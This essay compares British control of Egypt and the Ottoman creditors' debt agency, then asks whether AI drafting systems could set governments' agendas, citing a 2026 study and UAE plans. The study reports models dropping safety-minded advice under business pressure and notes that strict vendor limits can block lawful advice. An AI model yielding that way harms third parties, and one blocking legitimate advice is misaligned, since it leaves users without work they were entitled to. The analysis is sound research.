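The Organic Law of 1 May 1883 created the representative bodies that Dufferin had proposed. The Legislative Council had thirty members. The government named fourteen, provincial councils elected fourteen from their own members, and Cairo and a group of other towns chose one each. A larger Assembly consisted of the Council, the ministers and 46 elected delegates, who had to be literate and pay at least £E30 a year in direct taxes. The Assembly had to meet only once every two years, and the public could not attend the meetings of either body.

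Their powers were as follows:

| Matter | What the law allowed |
|---|---|
| Laws and general administrative decrees | The Council had to see them before they took effect. The government could ignore its opinion but had to give reasons, which the Council could not debate. |
| The budget | The Council could express opinions and wishes on each chapter. |
| Payments fixed by international agreement | The Council could not discuss them. |
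| New direct taxes | The Assembly had to approve them. |
| Public loans, canals, railways and land classes for the land tax | The government had to consult the Assembly but could ignore its views. |

The Council could delay a law only for as long as it took to give an opinion. This was much less power than the Chamber of Notables had claimed in 1882, when it sought a vote on half of the budget.

The Assembly's only veto was over new direct taxes, and it had little occasion to use it because Cromer made low taxation the first principle of his policy. Parliaments have often gained other powers by refusing money, but a government that can live on its existing taxes does not need to ask for more.

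The provincial councils could meet only when the Khedive issued a decree fixing the date and length of the session, and they never met more than once a year. Cromer thought the decree requirement had probably entered the law by accident, and he proposed reforming the councils shortly before he left Egypt.

He also complained that members of the Legislative Council asked for large tax changes and more public spending without considering the cost. He took this as a reason not to give them more power. But their lack of power may have contributed to the problem, since people who cannot decide a budget have less reason to check that their requests fit within it.

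### The ministerial crisis of 1893

Tewfik rarely resisted, and the system depended on that. He died on 7 January 1892, when his son Abbas was seventeen. The sultan's rules required a regency for a Khedive under eighteen, and Cromer feared that a regency would encourage intrigue. Someone suggested counting Abbas's age in Muslim years of 354 days. Cromer "jumped at the suggestion", because by that calendar Abbas had turned eighteen two weeks before his father died.

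Cromer's *Abbas II* (1915) gives a long account of the quarrels that followed. He published it just after Britain had deposed Abbas, hoping to strengthen British readers' approval of the decision. His remarks on the young man's character therefore deserve caution, and the telegrams he prints are better evidence.

On 15 January 1893 Abbas dismissed his prime minister, Mustapha Fehmi, who was friendly to the British and recovering from a serious illness. Abbas replaced him with Fakhry and also dismissed the ministers of finance and justice. Mustapha Fehmi had told the Khedive's messenger that Abbas had better consult Cromer first.

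Abbas had every legal right to change his ministers. Cromer admits that he would not have objected strongly to Fakhry's appointment if Abbas had asked him beforehand. He objected because Abbas had not consulted him, and he expected more such changes to follow. He persuaded Abbas to wait for London's answer before publishing the appointments. The new ministers went to their offices anyway, and Cromer ordered the senior British officials there not to recognise them.

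He also asked Lord Rosebery, the foreign secretary, for authority to take any steps that proved necessary. The cabinet declared that it expected to be consulted about a change of ministers and could not approve Fakhry, but it told Cromer to ask again before doing anything further. When he delivered this message, he could only warn Abbas that the matter might take "a more serious and complicated turn". The French consul-general declined to advise the Khedive, and Cromer was sure that Russia would not risk a serious quarrel for him.

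They reached a compromise on 18 January. Fakhry left office, Riaz became prime minister, and Mustapha Fehmi did not return. Abbas also declared, in words Cromer had dictated, that he would "most willingly adopt the advice" of the British government on all important questions.

Abbas had removed a pro-British prime minister, who did not return to the post until late 1895. But Abbas had failed to choose the successor, and he had now accepted in his own name a rule much like the one Granville had sent Baring confidentially nine years earlier.

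Crowds and deputations came to congratulate Abbas. Cromer asked for more troops, and the cabinet agreed on 23 January. A battalion was passing through the Suez Canal on its way home from India, and marched into Cairo a day after the announcement. *The Last Khedive but the First to Decolonise* links the dispatch of imperial troops to a different dispute, in which Abbas replaced British soldiers with Egyptians at the Alexandria fort in 1892. In both accounts, Cromer responded to a challenge to his influence by bringing in more soldiers.

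### The frontier incident of January 1894

Abbas then tried to gain influence through the army. Maher, a confidant of the Khedive, became under-secretary for war while Cromer was on leave in 1893. In January 1894 Abbas and Maher toured the garrisons on the upper Nile. At Wadi Halfa on the 19th, Abbas criticised the British officers at a parade. He told their commander, Herbert Kitchener, that it was "a disgrace that the Egyptian army should be so inefficient". Kitchener offered his resignation, and Abbas begged him to withdraw it.

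Cromer had been waiting to confront Abbas over an incident of this kind, which British voters would understand and which gave foreign governments no good reason to intervene. He proposed that Abbas remove Maher. Rosebery agreed and also demanded an order of the day praising the army and its British officers. If Abbas refused, Britain would consider putting the Egyptian army more directly under its own control and might publish a list of his insults to British officers.

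Riaz and Tigrane, the foreign minister, thought the Khedive had been foolish. The French consul-general asked for easier terms but did not get them. On 26 January Abbas declared in a published letter that he was entirely satisfied with the army. Maher became governor of Port Said, and Kitchener chose the man who replaced him. The ministry fell in April. Cromer writes that he could have saved it but kept quiet. This time Abbas consulted him about a successor and appointed Nubar, as Cromer advised.

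Abbas yielded much more completely in 1894 than in 1893. No ministers supported him, and the threat was specific. Britain was also threatening to take away the formal connection with the army that he still had.

### Which formal powers still had effect?

The Khedive could still dismiss a minister, though doing so did him some harm, but he could not appoint one whom Cromer opposed. He could inspect the army but had to praise it. His right to appeal to the sultan gained him nothing. When he went to Constantinople in the summer of 1893 to ask for help against the British, the sultan told him to be patient and stay on good terms with them.

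Abbas had more success with small appointments. During 1893, Cromer writes, officials obstructed British reforms "in a thousand petty ways". Many had nothing against the British, but they knew promotion depended on the Khedive and Riaz. Cromer could force a change of prime minister but could not interfere in every detail of the administration. Abbas's power over careers gave him some real authority, though more to slow decisions down than to make them.

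The religious endowments were another exception, because their director took orders directly from the Khedive. According to *The Last Khedive*, Abbas gave the post to his own secretary and used the endowments to recover land that Ismail had pledged for a Rothschild loan. He had his own people there reporting to him, which he lacked in the finance ministry.

### Did the veil matter?

The best evidence that Egypt's formal independence was a façade is what happened after Cromer left in 1907. By Cromer's account, his successor, Eldon Gorst, cut British guidance to a minimum, gave the Khedive more freedom and told ministers to act on their own responsibility. Lord Kitchener, who followed Gorst, controlled the Khedive strictly and succeeded, in Cromer's words, "by himself governing the Egyptians". Some changes to the assemblies followed, but Cromer thought they had no great political significance.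 Real authority had moved towards the Egyptians and then back to the British, each time mainly because Britain changed its consul-general.

The veil did limit the British, however. They needed Egyptians willing to be ministers, which gave Cherif his chance in 1884. They could not tax Europeans without the consent of the other powers. Cromer gave way on several small matters in 1892 so that nobody could accuse him of provoking a crisis, and in 1894 he moderated his demands partly to avoid giving hostile foreign diplomats an opening. These limits depended on outsiders who might object. When France and Russia stayed out, as they did in both crises, Abbas's legal rights did not save him. France stopped opposing Britain in Egypt after their 1904 agreement, and the veil probably protected Egyptians less after that.

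Egypt kept the Sinai peninsula partly because Britain found it useful to defend the Khedive's legal rights. The sultan's 1892 grant to Abbas would have returned Sinai to direct Turkish rule. Britain did not want Turkish soldiers beside the Suez Canal, and it blocked the document until the sultan's government accepted a frontier running to the Gulf of Aqaba. Britain argued that nobody could alter the grants defining Egypt's position without British consent. Cromer reports that the sultan tried again in 1905 and failed, after which a joint commission marked the border.

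Britain could also invoke such rights only when it needed them. In 1898 a French expedition reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile. According to *The Last Khedive*, the Egyptian press suspected that Britain was reviving Egypt's claim to the Sudan to keep the French out.

### The protectorate and after

Once Britain was at war with the Ottoman Empire, it could no longer govern Egypt as the sultan's province. In December 1914 it declared a protectorate, deposed Abbas, and gave his uncle Hussein Kamil the title of Sultan of Egypt. Hussein had at first refused. As in earlier cases, the refusal lost its force when a replacement seemed available, and he reluctantly accepted after a rumour that Britain would offer the throne to the Aga Khan, an Indian Muslim leader.

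Britain could have annexed Egypt outright. Cromer saw some advantages in annexation, but he approved of the milder choice because "genuine national feeling" had gathered around the ruling family. He also noted that the new sultan's succession had not been definitely settled, which left Britain free to revise the arrangement.

In February 1922, after a national uprising, Britain ended the protectorate and declared Egypt independent, but kept control of the country's defence, imperial communications, the protection of foreigners and minorities, and the Sudan. Several princes of the ruling family protested against these conditions. Egypt recovered control of its finances more slowly. The Caisse de la Dette lost most of its influence over spending after 1904 but survived until 1940. The 1937 Montreux treaty ended the Capitulations, which allowed Egypt to tax foreigners without their governments'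 consent.

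## How much did the Ottoman sultan lose to the creditors' revenue agency?

On 20 December 1881, Sultan Abdülhamid II, the Khedive's overlord, settled with his European creditors by issuing the Decree of Muharrem. The decree founded the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (OPDA) and let it collect certain taxes until he had paid off his foreign bonds. He lost a large part of his revenue and most of his say over how officials collected it. But the creditors got no seat in his cabinet, and he continued to run his army and foreign policy.

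### The bargain of December 1881

The government had already given up much of this revenue once. After the default of 1875 it could borrow little in Europe, so it turned to the bankers of Galata, a district of Constantinople, and to the Imperial Ottoman Bank, which British and French bankers owned. In November 1879 it let these lenders collect the taxes on salt, tobacco, spirits, stamps, silk and fish for ten years and repay themselves first.

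But the government could still cancel this agreement. Early in 1881 it threatened to do so unless the bank advanced another LT 1 million (Ottoman lira, at LT 1.1 to £1) for military preparations against Greece, according to Birdal's *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt* (2010). The more the bank lent, the more it stood to lose from a cancellation, so it had good reason to want a settlement that the sultan would find hard to undo.

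The foreign bondholders also wanted such an arrangement, but they had quarrelled for years because those with loans secured by particular taxes did not want to share the revenue with those whose loans were unsecured. The government played one group off against the other. The 1881 decree paid most of the foreign bonds from a single pool of revenue. If the sultan then stopped paying, he would harm creditors in half a dozen countries at once, and their governments would be more likely to act together. The main change was that he could no longer take back the taxes assigned to the creditors.

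In return he owed much less. Birdal puts the debt in default at £252.8 million before the settlement and £106.4 million after it, a cut of about 58 per cent. Ecchia (2010), in *The economic policy of the Ottoman Empire (1876-1922)*, starts from nearly the same total but describes a cut of almost half. Even the total was disputed at the time. Stolz (2021) recounts in *‘Impossible to provide an accurate estimate’* that leading British bondholders worked with accountants and statisticians to find an accurate way to measure the Ottoman debt and concluded that there was none. Each method favoured some creditors over others.

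The sultan assigned these revenues to the OPDA until it had paid off the debt:

- the salt and tobacco monopolies
- the taxes on stamps and spirits
- the tax on fish in and around Constantinople
- the tithe on silk in certain districts
- the tribute from Bulgaria, the revenue of Eastern Rumelia and the surplus from Cyprus

The Galata bankers and the Ottoman Bank received the first LT 590,000 each year. Four-fifths of the rest went to interest on the other bonds and one-fifth to paying them off. The treasury would get something back only if the revenues exceeded 5 per cent of the reduced debt, or about LT 5.9 million a year. In the early 1880s, by Ecchia's figures, the central government's other taxes together brought in about LT 16 million, so the sultan had little prospect of receiving any of this money.

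### A council of bondholders and a staff of Ottomans

The OPDA's council had seven members. According to Birdal, two represented French bondholders, one represented both the British and the Dutch, and Germany, Austria, Italy and the Ottoman government had one each. Ecchia gives one of the two French seats to the Ottoman Bank instead. Bondholders' organisations or banks chose the foreign members, except for the Italian, whom the Rome Chamber of Commerce chose. The Caisse in Egypt, however, consisted of official government representatives. The difference was smaller in practice, because European governments influenced the choice of OPDA members and sometimes chose them directly.

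The Ottoman government could send a commissioner to the council's meetings and examine its books, but could not otherwise interfere. This was roughly the reverse of the Controllers' position in Cairo.

The council hired and dismissed its own staff, although they were legally employees of the Ottoman state. In its first year it employed 5,704 officers, 88 of them foreigners. By 1912 it had more employees than the Ottoman finance ministry. It paid them adequately and on time, which the government often failed to do. In its report for 1883, the council estimated that about fifty people applied for every vacancy in Constantinople.

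Edgar Vincent, who represented the British, Dutch and Belgian bondholders, wanted Ottoman subjects to collect the revenue and the few foreigners to inspect their work. He thought nothing could endanger the system more than "to levy heavy taxes by means of foreigners", and gave the recent rising in Egypt as an example. Baring and de Blignières had similarly decided to be seen as little as possible.

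The agency's methods varied with the tax. Fishermen brought their catch to an auction run by an OPDA agent, who took 20 per cent of the price, plus 3 per cent for expenses. A disease had ruined much of the silk industry, so the agency consulted Louis Pasteur, opened a school to teach silk growers his method of raising healthy silkworm eggs, and required growers to have a licence. Its revenue from the silk tithe rose from LT 13,219 in 1881–82 to LT 131,217 in 1907–8.

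Salt was harder because smugglers sold so much of it. The agency cut its prices in the districts where they sold the most, but it could not patrol the Black Sea coast itself, and the government often ignored the smuggling there. When cholera broke out in Russian ports in 1892, the Ottoman government sent cruisers to enforce a quarantine. The smugglers could not get past them, and within a year the agency's salt revenue in the region rose by about half. The sultan's ships could have stopped much of the smuggling all along, but he had little reason to pay for patrols while the creditors kept the proceeds.

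### What could the sultan change on his own?

The sultan could not repeal the decree without risking a confrontation with the creditors' governments. A French member of the council, de la Boulinière, wrote that any violation would justify "the immediate intervention of the interested powers". Nobody knows whether the powers would have agreed to intervene, but bondholders believed their governments would support the agency. Ordinary disagreements between the government and the council went to arbitration, with two arbitrators from each side, who could add a fifth.

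The sultan kept his power to make laws, and the agency needed it. Its council could reform how it collected its revenues only if the changes placed no new burden on the population and did not conflict with existing law.

The sultan could evidently defy the agency over modest sums, though not every time. The government exempted Constantinople's newspapers from the stamp tax, which cost the agency about LT 10,000 a year. The agency objected that the decree forbade exemptions without its agreement, but the newspapers stayed exempt. The government also created a stamp to help Muslim refugees and required it on many documents that already carried the agency's stamps. The agency objected that this taxed the same papers twice, again without success. It did win a dispute over the duties on passports and travel permits, which the government gave to the police in 1885–86 but returned to the agency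 in 1888 with compensation.

In some matters, treaties with other countries limited the sultan more than the council did. He could not raise customs duties without the consent of the European powers. When they allowed an increase from 8 to 11 per cent in 1907, they required him to spend three-quarters of the extra money on reforms in his Macedonian provinces, and the rest went to the OPDA.

These treaties hurt the agency too, so it sometimes sided with the sultan against them. Foreigners had refused to pay the stamp tax, and European embassies had resisted a law that would have made foreigners pay. The agency kept pressing for the change, and from 1904 the tax applied to every resident. Stamp revenue rose by 54 per cent in 1904–5. In Egypt, the Controllers had failed to make European householders pay the house tax. The agency served bondholders, who gained when other Europeans paid Ottoman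 taxes, whereas the Controllers depended on governments that also had merchants and residents to protect.

### How much of the state's revenue did it take?

Historians give quite different answers:

| Date | What the figure counts | Share of state revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881 | Revenues assigned by the decree | More than a quarter | Stolz |
| 1881 | Revenues assigned by the decree | More than a third | Birdal |
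| 1903–4 | Receipts under the decree | About 13 per cent | Birdal |
| 1911 | Receipts under the decree | 17 per cent | Birdal |
| Up to 1914 | All revenues under the agency's control | About a third | Birdal |

The fall in the decree's share from a quarter or more in 1881 to 13 per cent in 1903–4 is hard to believe. Birdal reports that receipts under the decree grew by 160 per cent in about thirty years, while the government's other tax revenue, by Ecchia's figures, roughly doubled over the same period, so the decree's share should have risen somewhat. The estimates for 1881 probably count something different from the later ones, so the two cannot be compared to show a trend.

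We can be more confident that the agency's control spread well beyond the revenues originally listed in the decree. By 1898 it was collecting over £1 million a year more from other revenues than from those on the list. The government had handed over these other revenues itself, because lenders charged it less when the agency managed the security for their loans. The agency was involved in 18 of the 25 foreign loans the government took out between 1881 and 1914. Its members worried at first that associating their name with new loans would damage their credit.

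### The tobacco Régie

Tobacco brought in about 35 per cent of the agency's revenue in its first years. About 430 manufacturers cut and packed it for sale in the empire, and they had to buy official paper bands to show they had paid the duty. Agency officials complained that manufacturers put cheap bands on good tobacco and paid inspectors bribes worth more than a year's salary.

In 1883 the agency and the government granted the tobacco monopoly to a private company, known as the Régie, for thirty years. The Ottoman Bank held half of the company, and banks in Vienna and Berlin held the rest. The private factories had to close, which left the Régie as the only legal maker of cigarettes. It had to buy all the tobacco that growers did not export, so it wanted them to grow less. Under the concession, growers in several districts, most of them around Constantinople, had to stop growing tobacco.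 The Régie hired armed guards, known as *kolcus*, to catch smugglers.

The Régie had much more control over people's work than a tax collector normally has. A farmer who had once owed the state a share of his crop now also had to deal with a foreign company that bought the crop, sold the finished product and had its own armed men. The OPDA kept the tithe on tobacco and received a fixed LT 750,000 a year from the Régie, plus a share of its profits. The government's share of the profits started at 30 per cent and rose to 75 per cent of anything above LT 2 million, partly to give it a reason to help fight smuggling.

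Tobacco growers protested widely against the Régie. Birdal suggests that this suited both the creditors' agency, which escaped some of the blame, and the sultan, who could remain the ruler to whom his subjects appealed. In Egypt the Controllers had needed Riaz to put his name to their decisions, whereas here the ruler benefited from having foreigners' names on an unpopular policy. This gave the sultan no more control over the Régie, but it helps to explain why he tolerated it.

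### The revision of 1903

The sultan had little reason to help the assigned revenues grow, because he gained almost nothing when they did. A decree of 14 September 1903 changed this. *French Foreign Policy and Financial Institutions in the Process of the Consolidation* (Sefer 2024) describes how the decree merged the remaining series of bonds, cut their capital considerably and raised the interest from 1 to 4 per cent. With payments to the old bondholders fixed, 75 per cent of any surplus went to the Ottoman state and 25 per cent to the agency. In exchange, according to Ecchia, the government promised to do more against smuggling.

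This was an improvement for the sultan, but it took nearly two years of negotiation, mostly with French financiers. French investors held Ottoman bonds worth almost LT 43 million, nearly five times as much as investors in Belgium, the next largest group. The government first engaged Maurice Rouvier, a French politician with friends in banking, to prepare the plan, but he withdrew in 1902 when he became France's finance minister.

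The French government took an interest because the sultan meant to use his share of the surplus for the Baghdad Railway, in which Germans held the largest stake. Railway companies in the empire usually received a guarantee under which the state paid the difference if a line earned less than an agreed sum per kilometre. The sultan had won back some revenue and used it for a project that France disliked, but foreign companies would not build the line on his promise alone, so he pledged the money again almost at once as security for the guarantee.

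### Did the agency make the sultan stronger?

Older Turkish accounts mostly describe the OPDA as an instrument of European imperialism. Blaisdell, an American who wrote one of the early studies in the late 1920s, has a more mixed view. In passages that Birdal quotes or summarises, he calls the agency both an outpost of imperialism and an example of good financial management, and considers it "less of an evil" than the official commission of foreign governments that the sultan had feared.

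Birdal argues that the agency lowered the sultan's borrowing costs by making it harder for him to break his word. Before 1881 lenders could not trust the government's accounts or its promises. Afterwards the agency published detailed reports and paid bondholders before the sultan could use the money. Ottoman bonds had paid an average of 5.7 percentage points more than British government bonds, and after 1881 the gap fell to 2.1 points. The share of its loans' face value that the government received, after discounts and commissions, rose from 54 to 88 per cent.

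The agency was probably responsible for much of the fall in interest, but not all of it. The settlement also cut the debt roughly in half, which made the empire a safer borrower regardless of who collected its taxes. Because the two changes came together, we can't tell from the fall in interest how much each contributed.

Stolz reports a stronger claim by another historian, Tunçer, who compared the OPDA with similar bodies in Egypt, Greece and Serbia. Tunçer argues that foreign control served as a tool of the Ottoman state and that the government's cooperation with that control made borrowing cheaper. The argument has some merit, since the government did voluntarily hand over additional taxes. But it did so from a weak bargaining position, because nobody would lend on the same terms without the agency.

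Ecchia is less sure that cheaper loans helped the government. They let it put off reforms and go on borrowing. From 1882 to 1913 it paid an average of £3.7 million a year on its foreign debt and received £1.8 million a year in new loans. On the eve of the First World War, debt payments made up almost 30 per cent of government spending, and Ecchia thinks that only the war prevented another default.

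The railways are the best test of whether the sultan gained more from the borrowed money than it cost him, but the evidence is divided. Eldem, whose figures Birdal cites, calculated that the railways raised the government's tax receipts by about LT 2.5 million between 1889 and 1914, roughly LT 600,000 more than it paid the Anatolian Railway Company. Ecchia holds that the extra taxes did not cover the guarantees. Even on Eldem's figures, the gain was small for 25 years. The lines also made distant provinces easier for the government to reach, which mattered to a ruler trying to hold an empire together, but the tax receipts do not show that benefit.

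### Why losing revenue was different from losing the cabinet

The OPDA received a smaller share of the revenue than Egypt's creditors had in 1880. Unlike the Controllers, it had no seat among the ministers, so it could not object in cabinet to a rise in army pay, as they had done in 1881. Nor could it tell the sultan which ministers to appoint. Shortly before the First World War, the Ottoman government was spending close to 40 per cent of its budget on the armed forces. Blaisdell counted five wars and three revolutions in the forty years after the decree. The government never formally tried to escape its obligations in that time, but its creditors did not decide whether it went to war or who held power in Constantinople.

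Foreigners tried advising the Ottoman government before they took over its taxes. Blaisdell's chapter *Increasing Ottoman Indebtedness* describes two commissioners whom Britain and France sent in the 1850s to check how the government spent a war loan. The government put them off with "ruses and evasions". In 1859 another group of foreigners joined the finance ministry as consultants, and the government avoided defining their duties. Baring's position in Cairo looked much like theirs on paper, but the Khedive could not dismiss him and had just watched the powers bring down his father. Access to the accounts therefore gave Baring more influence than the earlier advisers had, because the Khedive could not safely ignore what he found.

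However, the creditors may have taken only the sultan's revenue partly because he was already powerful. Britain, France, Germany, Austria and Russia all had interests in the Ottoman Empire, and each had reason to stop the others from controlling it. Ottoman ministers had long made use of this rivalry. An official commission of foreign governments might have turned into something like the Control in Egypt, but the sultan was strong enough to get a private council instead. Egypt also had a British garrison after 1882, while no foreign army occupied Constantinople until the end of the First World War. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot establish how much a seat in the cabinet matters by itself.

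The creditors also had some influence outside the agency. Members of its council sat on the boards of railway companies, and the council usually supported those companies in disputes with the government. European governments sometimes blocked an Ottoman loan until the sultan had met some other demand. A ruler who needs to borrow every few years will take such demands into account, just as a government that depends on taxes from AI companies might hesitate to offend them.

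The sultan's sovereignty was nominal over the assigned revenues, where the staff were legally his officials but took their orders from the bondholders' council. Elsewhere he could still refuse advice and get a different result, so on balance the Ottoman Empire as a whole was not a case of nominal sovereignty. To keep that power, he gave up the use of some revenue and pledged future revenues one loan at a time. This process had no obvious stopping point, and his government might have lost a good deal more after another default.

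### How the agency ended

The First World War took away much of the creditors' power over the Ottoman government. In 1914 the government raised import duties to 15 per cent, and in 1916 it replaced the single rate with a tariff of its own design. The Allies restored the old duties when they occupied Constantinople after the war, but the Turkish nationalists, who were setting up a rival government, rejected the change. The nationalists abolished the sultanate in November 1922.

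The debt remained after the sultan was gone, and in March 1923 the agency was still administering more than LT 56 million of loans from outside the decree, as well as what remained of the old ones. That year's peace conference at Lausanne renegotiated the Ottoman debt and divided it among the empire's successor states, so there was no longer a single treasury for a creditors' agency to operate alongside. The treaty also abolished the Capitulations and promised Turkey full control of its tariffs from 1929. The Régie, which had obtained a second concession in 1913, lost its monopoly in 1925. The new republic still had to pay its share of the sultan's debts, and it kept the railways that some of the loans had financed.

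## Could AI systems choose the options a government considers?

An AI system that drafted a government's bills could have the same kind of influence as the commission that wrote Egypt's 1880 debt settlement, even if ministers and legislators were free to refuse every draft. Its influence would depend mostly on what happened after a refusal and on whether anyone else could produce a workable alternative.

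### The agenda setter and the fallback

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models the agenda setter as a public body that proposes a budget to voters. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level already fixed by law, such as zero or last year's budget. The setter wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps for good motives, as when a school superintendent sincerely believes that the community needs better schools.

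Suppose a legislature wants to spend 50 on some service and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If the fallback is 20, refusing a proposal leaves it 30 short, so it will accept a budget up to 30 too high, and the setter can get 80. If the fallback is 0, the legislature will accept 100, twice what it wants. If the fallback is 45, the setter can get only 55.

In all these cases, the legislature freely votes yes. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will pay for a new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a new one so expensive that every one of them would have preferred a cheaper one, though no one could tell this from the vote alone.

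The model assumes that the setter knows exactly what the voters want, that there is only one vote, and that the voters do not bargain with each other. Rosenthal himself wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The 1978 paper contains no data, but it proposes a test on school districts in Oregon, where the fallback depended on what each district had spent in 1916.

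Romer and Rosenthal's simplifying assumption that the setter cannot change the fallback may understate the setter's power. The British in Cairo could change it, as Baring did in 1884 by threatening to govern directly. With AI, the fallback could get worse without any threat. If a ministry has let its legal drafters go, refusing the system's draft may mean having no bill that year, which is like the fallback dropping from 20 to 0 in the example above.

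### What is the right to amend worth?

If any member can propose an amendment, the setter's power disappears. A member can move to replace 80 with 50, which the legislature prefers and will pass whatever the fallback is.

Amending a bill is easy when it consists of one number. A member who wants to cut a health bill from 80 to 50 has to decide which services to reduce, rewrite the clauses that mention them and estimate what the new version would cost. Colleagues may reasonably prefer a bill with a cost estimate to an amendment without one. Romer and Rosenthal trace the agenda setter's power to "barriers to entry" in formulating alternatives. A right to amend removes the legal barrier, but members still have to draft the alternative and estimate its cost. Egypt's ministers lacked credible figures of their own when the Controllers presented the 1880 budget.

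A government can also get around amendments by making its proposal harder to refuse. In Italy in 1995, deputies proposed more than 150 amendments to a budget. The prime minister passed the budget without the amendments by calling a vote of confidence, which meant deputies could not reject it without bringing down his government.

A good fallback protects a legislature less if the setter can keep making proposals. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) study a setter who adapts each new proposal to whatever the legislature has just adopted. They prove that the setter gets its favourite outcome regardless of the original fallback, provided preferences meet a condition that usually holds when many different policies are possible. The condition fails when the legislature is choosing a single budget figure, because no majority would vote to change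 a budget of 50 once it was adopted.

It does hold when people are dividing money. Suppose three districts share a fund of 90, and the setter wants the money for itself. Two votes out of three are enough to pass a proposal:

| | District A | District B | District C | Setter | Who gains and votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| Proposal 1 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 20 | A and B |
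| Proposal 2 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 45 | A and C |
| Proposal 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 75 | B and C |
| Proposal 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 83 | A and B |

After four votes, each won by a majority, the districts have 7 between them. The voters in this example are short-sighted, and real ones would probably become suspicious after the second proposal. But Ali and colleagues assume voters who think ahead, and the setter still wins.

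All these results require an agenda setter with preferences. An AI drafting system may have no aims of its own, but its drafts could still lean consistently in one direction because of how its vendor trained it or how a ministry instructed it. If the lean comes from the ministry, the ministers are the agenda setters, and the legislature has lost control to them rather than to the AI. If it comes from the vendor, the ministers may not control it either.

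### How far can a customer move an AI model's advice?

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) tested whether organisations can change the recommendations of commercial AI models when their own circumstances change. Companies usually train a base model on a large amount of text, then adjust it towards values they have chosen, such as honesty and avoiding harm. This adjustment is called alignment training. Customers can write their own instructions for the finished model, but they cannot normally undo the training.

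Park wrote 20 business scenarios, each with two options, in six domains: physical safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, autonomy and the welfare of third parties. In one, tests at a food company show contamination below the legal limit but rising. The company can continue production and monitor the problem, or stop and find the source. Stopping fits the values that AI companies publish, while continuing serves the firm's other interests. Park gave the models each scenario 50 times without further context. He then repeated the test with each of three kinds of pressure: duties to shareholders, a financial crisis and threats from competitors.

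He used four small models released in 2024 and 2025, including the same Llama model before and after alignment training. A reversal means a model first favoured the option closer to the company's values and then, under pressure, chose the other more than half the time.

| Model | Decisions where it first favoured the company's values | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
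| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The comparison between the two Llama versions is the best evidence that the later training made the advice more rigid, because the models are otherwise the same. Park takes the even split in the version without that training to mean it had no general leaning. But a small model that was partly guessing would also split its answers about evenly and be easy to sway, so the table may overstate how much flexibility the training removed.

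The companies' models differed most on the welfare of third parties, where GPT-5 mini reversed in 78 per cent of the tests and Claude Haiku in 11 per cent. Neither model reversed on physical safety or honesty. A customer's choice of supplier therefore affected which recommendations the customer could get.

Park also calculates how far a model's answers have to move before it changes its recommendation. If it chooses an option with probability p, the shortest distance to an even split is ½ ln(1 ÷ 4p(1 − p)). The distance is measured in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. This reversal threshold is zero for an undecided model, 0.51 nats for one that favours an option 90 per cent of the time, and 1.61 nats, about three times as high, for one that favours it 99 per cent of the time.

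In Park's theory, alignment training limits how far a customer can move the answers. If the threshold is above this limit, nothing the customer writes will reverse the recommendation. The figures of 0.51 and 1.61 are calculated from the formula, not measured, and customers cannot observe the limit. The aligned Llama model behaved roughly as the theory predicts, reversing in two of the four decisions with the lowest thresholds and in none of the nine with the highest. But the sample is small, and most people would expect a strong preference to be harder to reverse even without the theory.

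In a second experiment, Park asked the two Llama versions to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions. The base model put shareholders first 69 per cent of the time and customers first 8 per cent of the time. For the aligned model, the figures were 28 and 42 per cent. The training hardly made the overall weights more equal, so it mostly replaced one set of priorities with another. A finance ministry that asked an AI model to rank spending proposals might likewise get an order of priorities it had not chosen. But Park tested firms' decisions, and the same groups might not gain or lose in a public budget.

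Park's experiment does not support his conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem. He applied each kind of pressure through a short piece of background, such as a statement that the company would probably go bankrupt within months. He did not tell the models which priorities to adopt, or ask them to make the best case for the other option. A ministry could easily do both. A model that recommends stopping production might still write a competent plan for continuing if asked. The limits on its recommendations matter most when a ministry asks it to choose the best few options from a long list.

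The companies often have good reasons for these limits too. Few people would want a food company's AI adviser to become less strict about contamination because the company was short of money. Park points out that loosening a model to allow more legitimate advice may also allow more harmful advice. But strict limits can block legitimate advice. In his example, a model trained strictly against discrimination might not endorse a law that requires hospitals to allocate scarce treatment by clinical criteria. A private company's limit could therefore conflict with a law passed by an elected legislature. A government could avoid this by training and running its own model, a case that Park leaves out.

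### Drafting laws in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI propose legislation. In January 2026 the Cabinet's General Secretariat published a white paper it had written with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC. WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes a planned "digital twin" of the country's laws that would track their effects in real time, propose amendments and simulate the results. People would still make the decisions "at every critical point".

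The government was still developing the system in November. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said then that the government hoped to make it available the following year to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The aim is to speed up the issuing of legislation by up to 70 per cent. The system would look for gaps in the law and propose drafts, which specialists would review.

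An AI system that identifies which gaps need a law would influence the agenda before anyone saw a draft. A specialist can correct a bad clause but is less likely to notice a problem that the system never raised. The same system would also predict a draft's effects and assess the results after it became law, so a legislator with a different proposal might have to rely on it to compare the two.

The two announcements don't make clear what legislators could change in a draft, whether anyone outside the Cabinet's staff could adjust how the system looks for gaps, or where the time savings would come from. Reviewers would lose nothing if the savings came from faster drafting, but they would have less chance to think of alternatives if the government shortened their part of the process.

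Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* reports that the Cabinet announced a broader goal in April 2026. It wanted half of federal government sectors, services and operations to move within two years to agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some autonomy.

### Albania's AI minister

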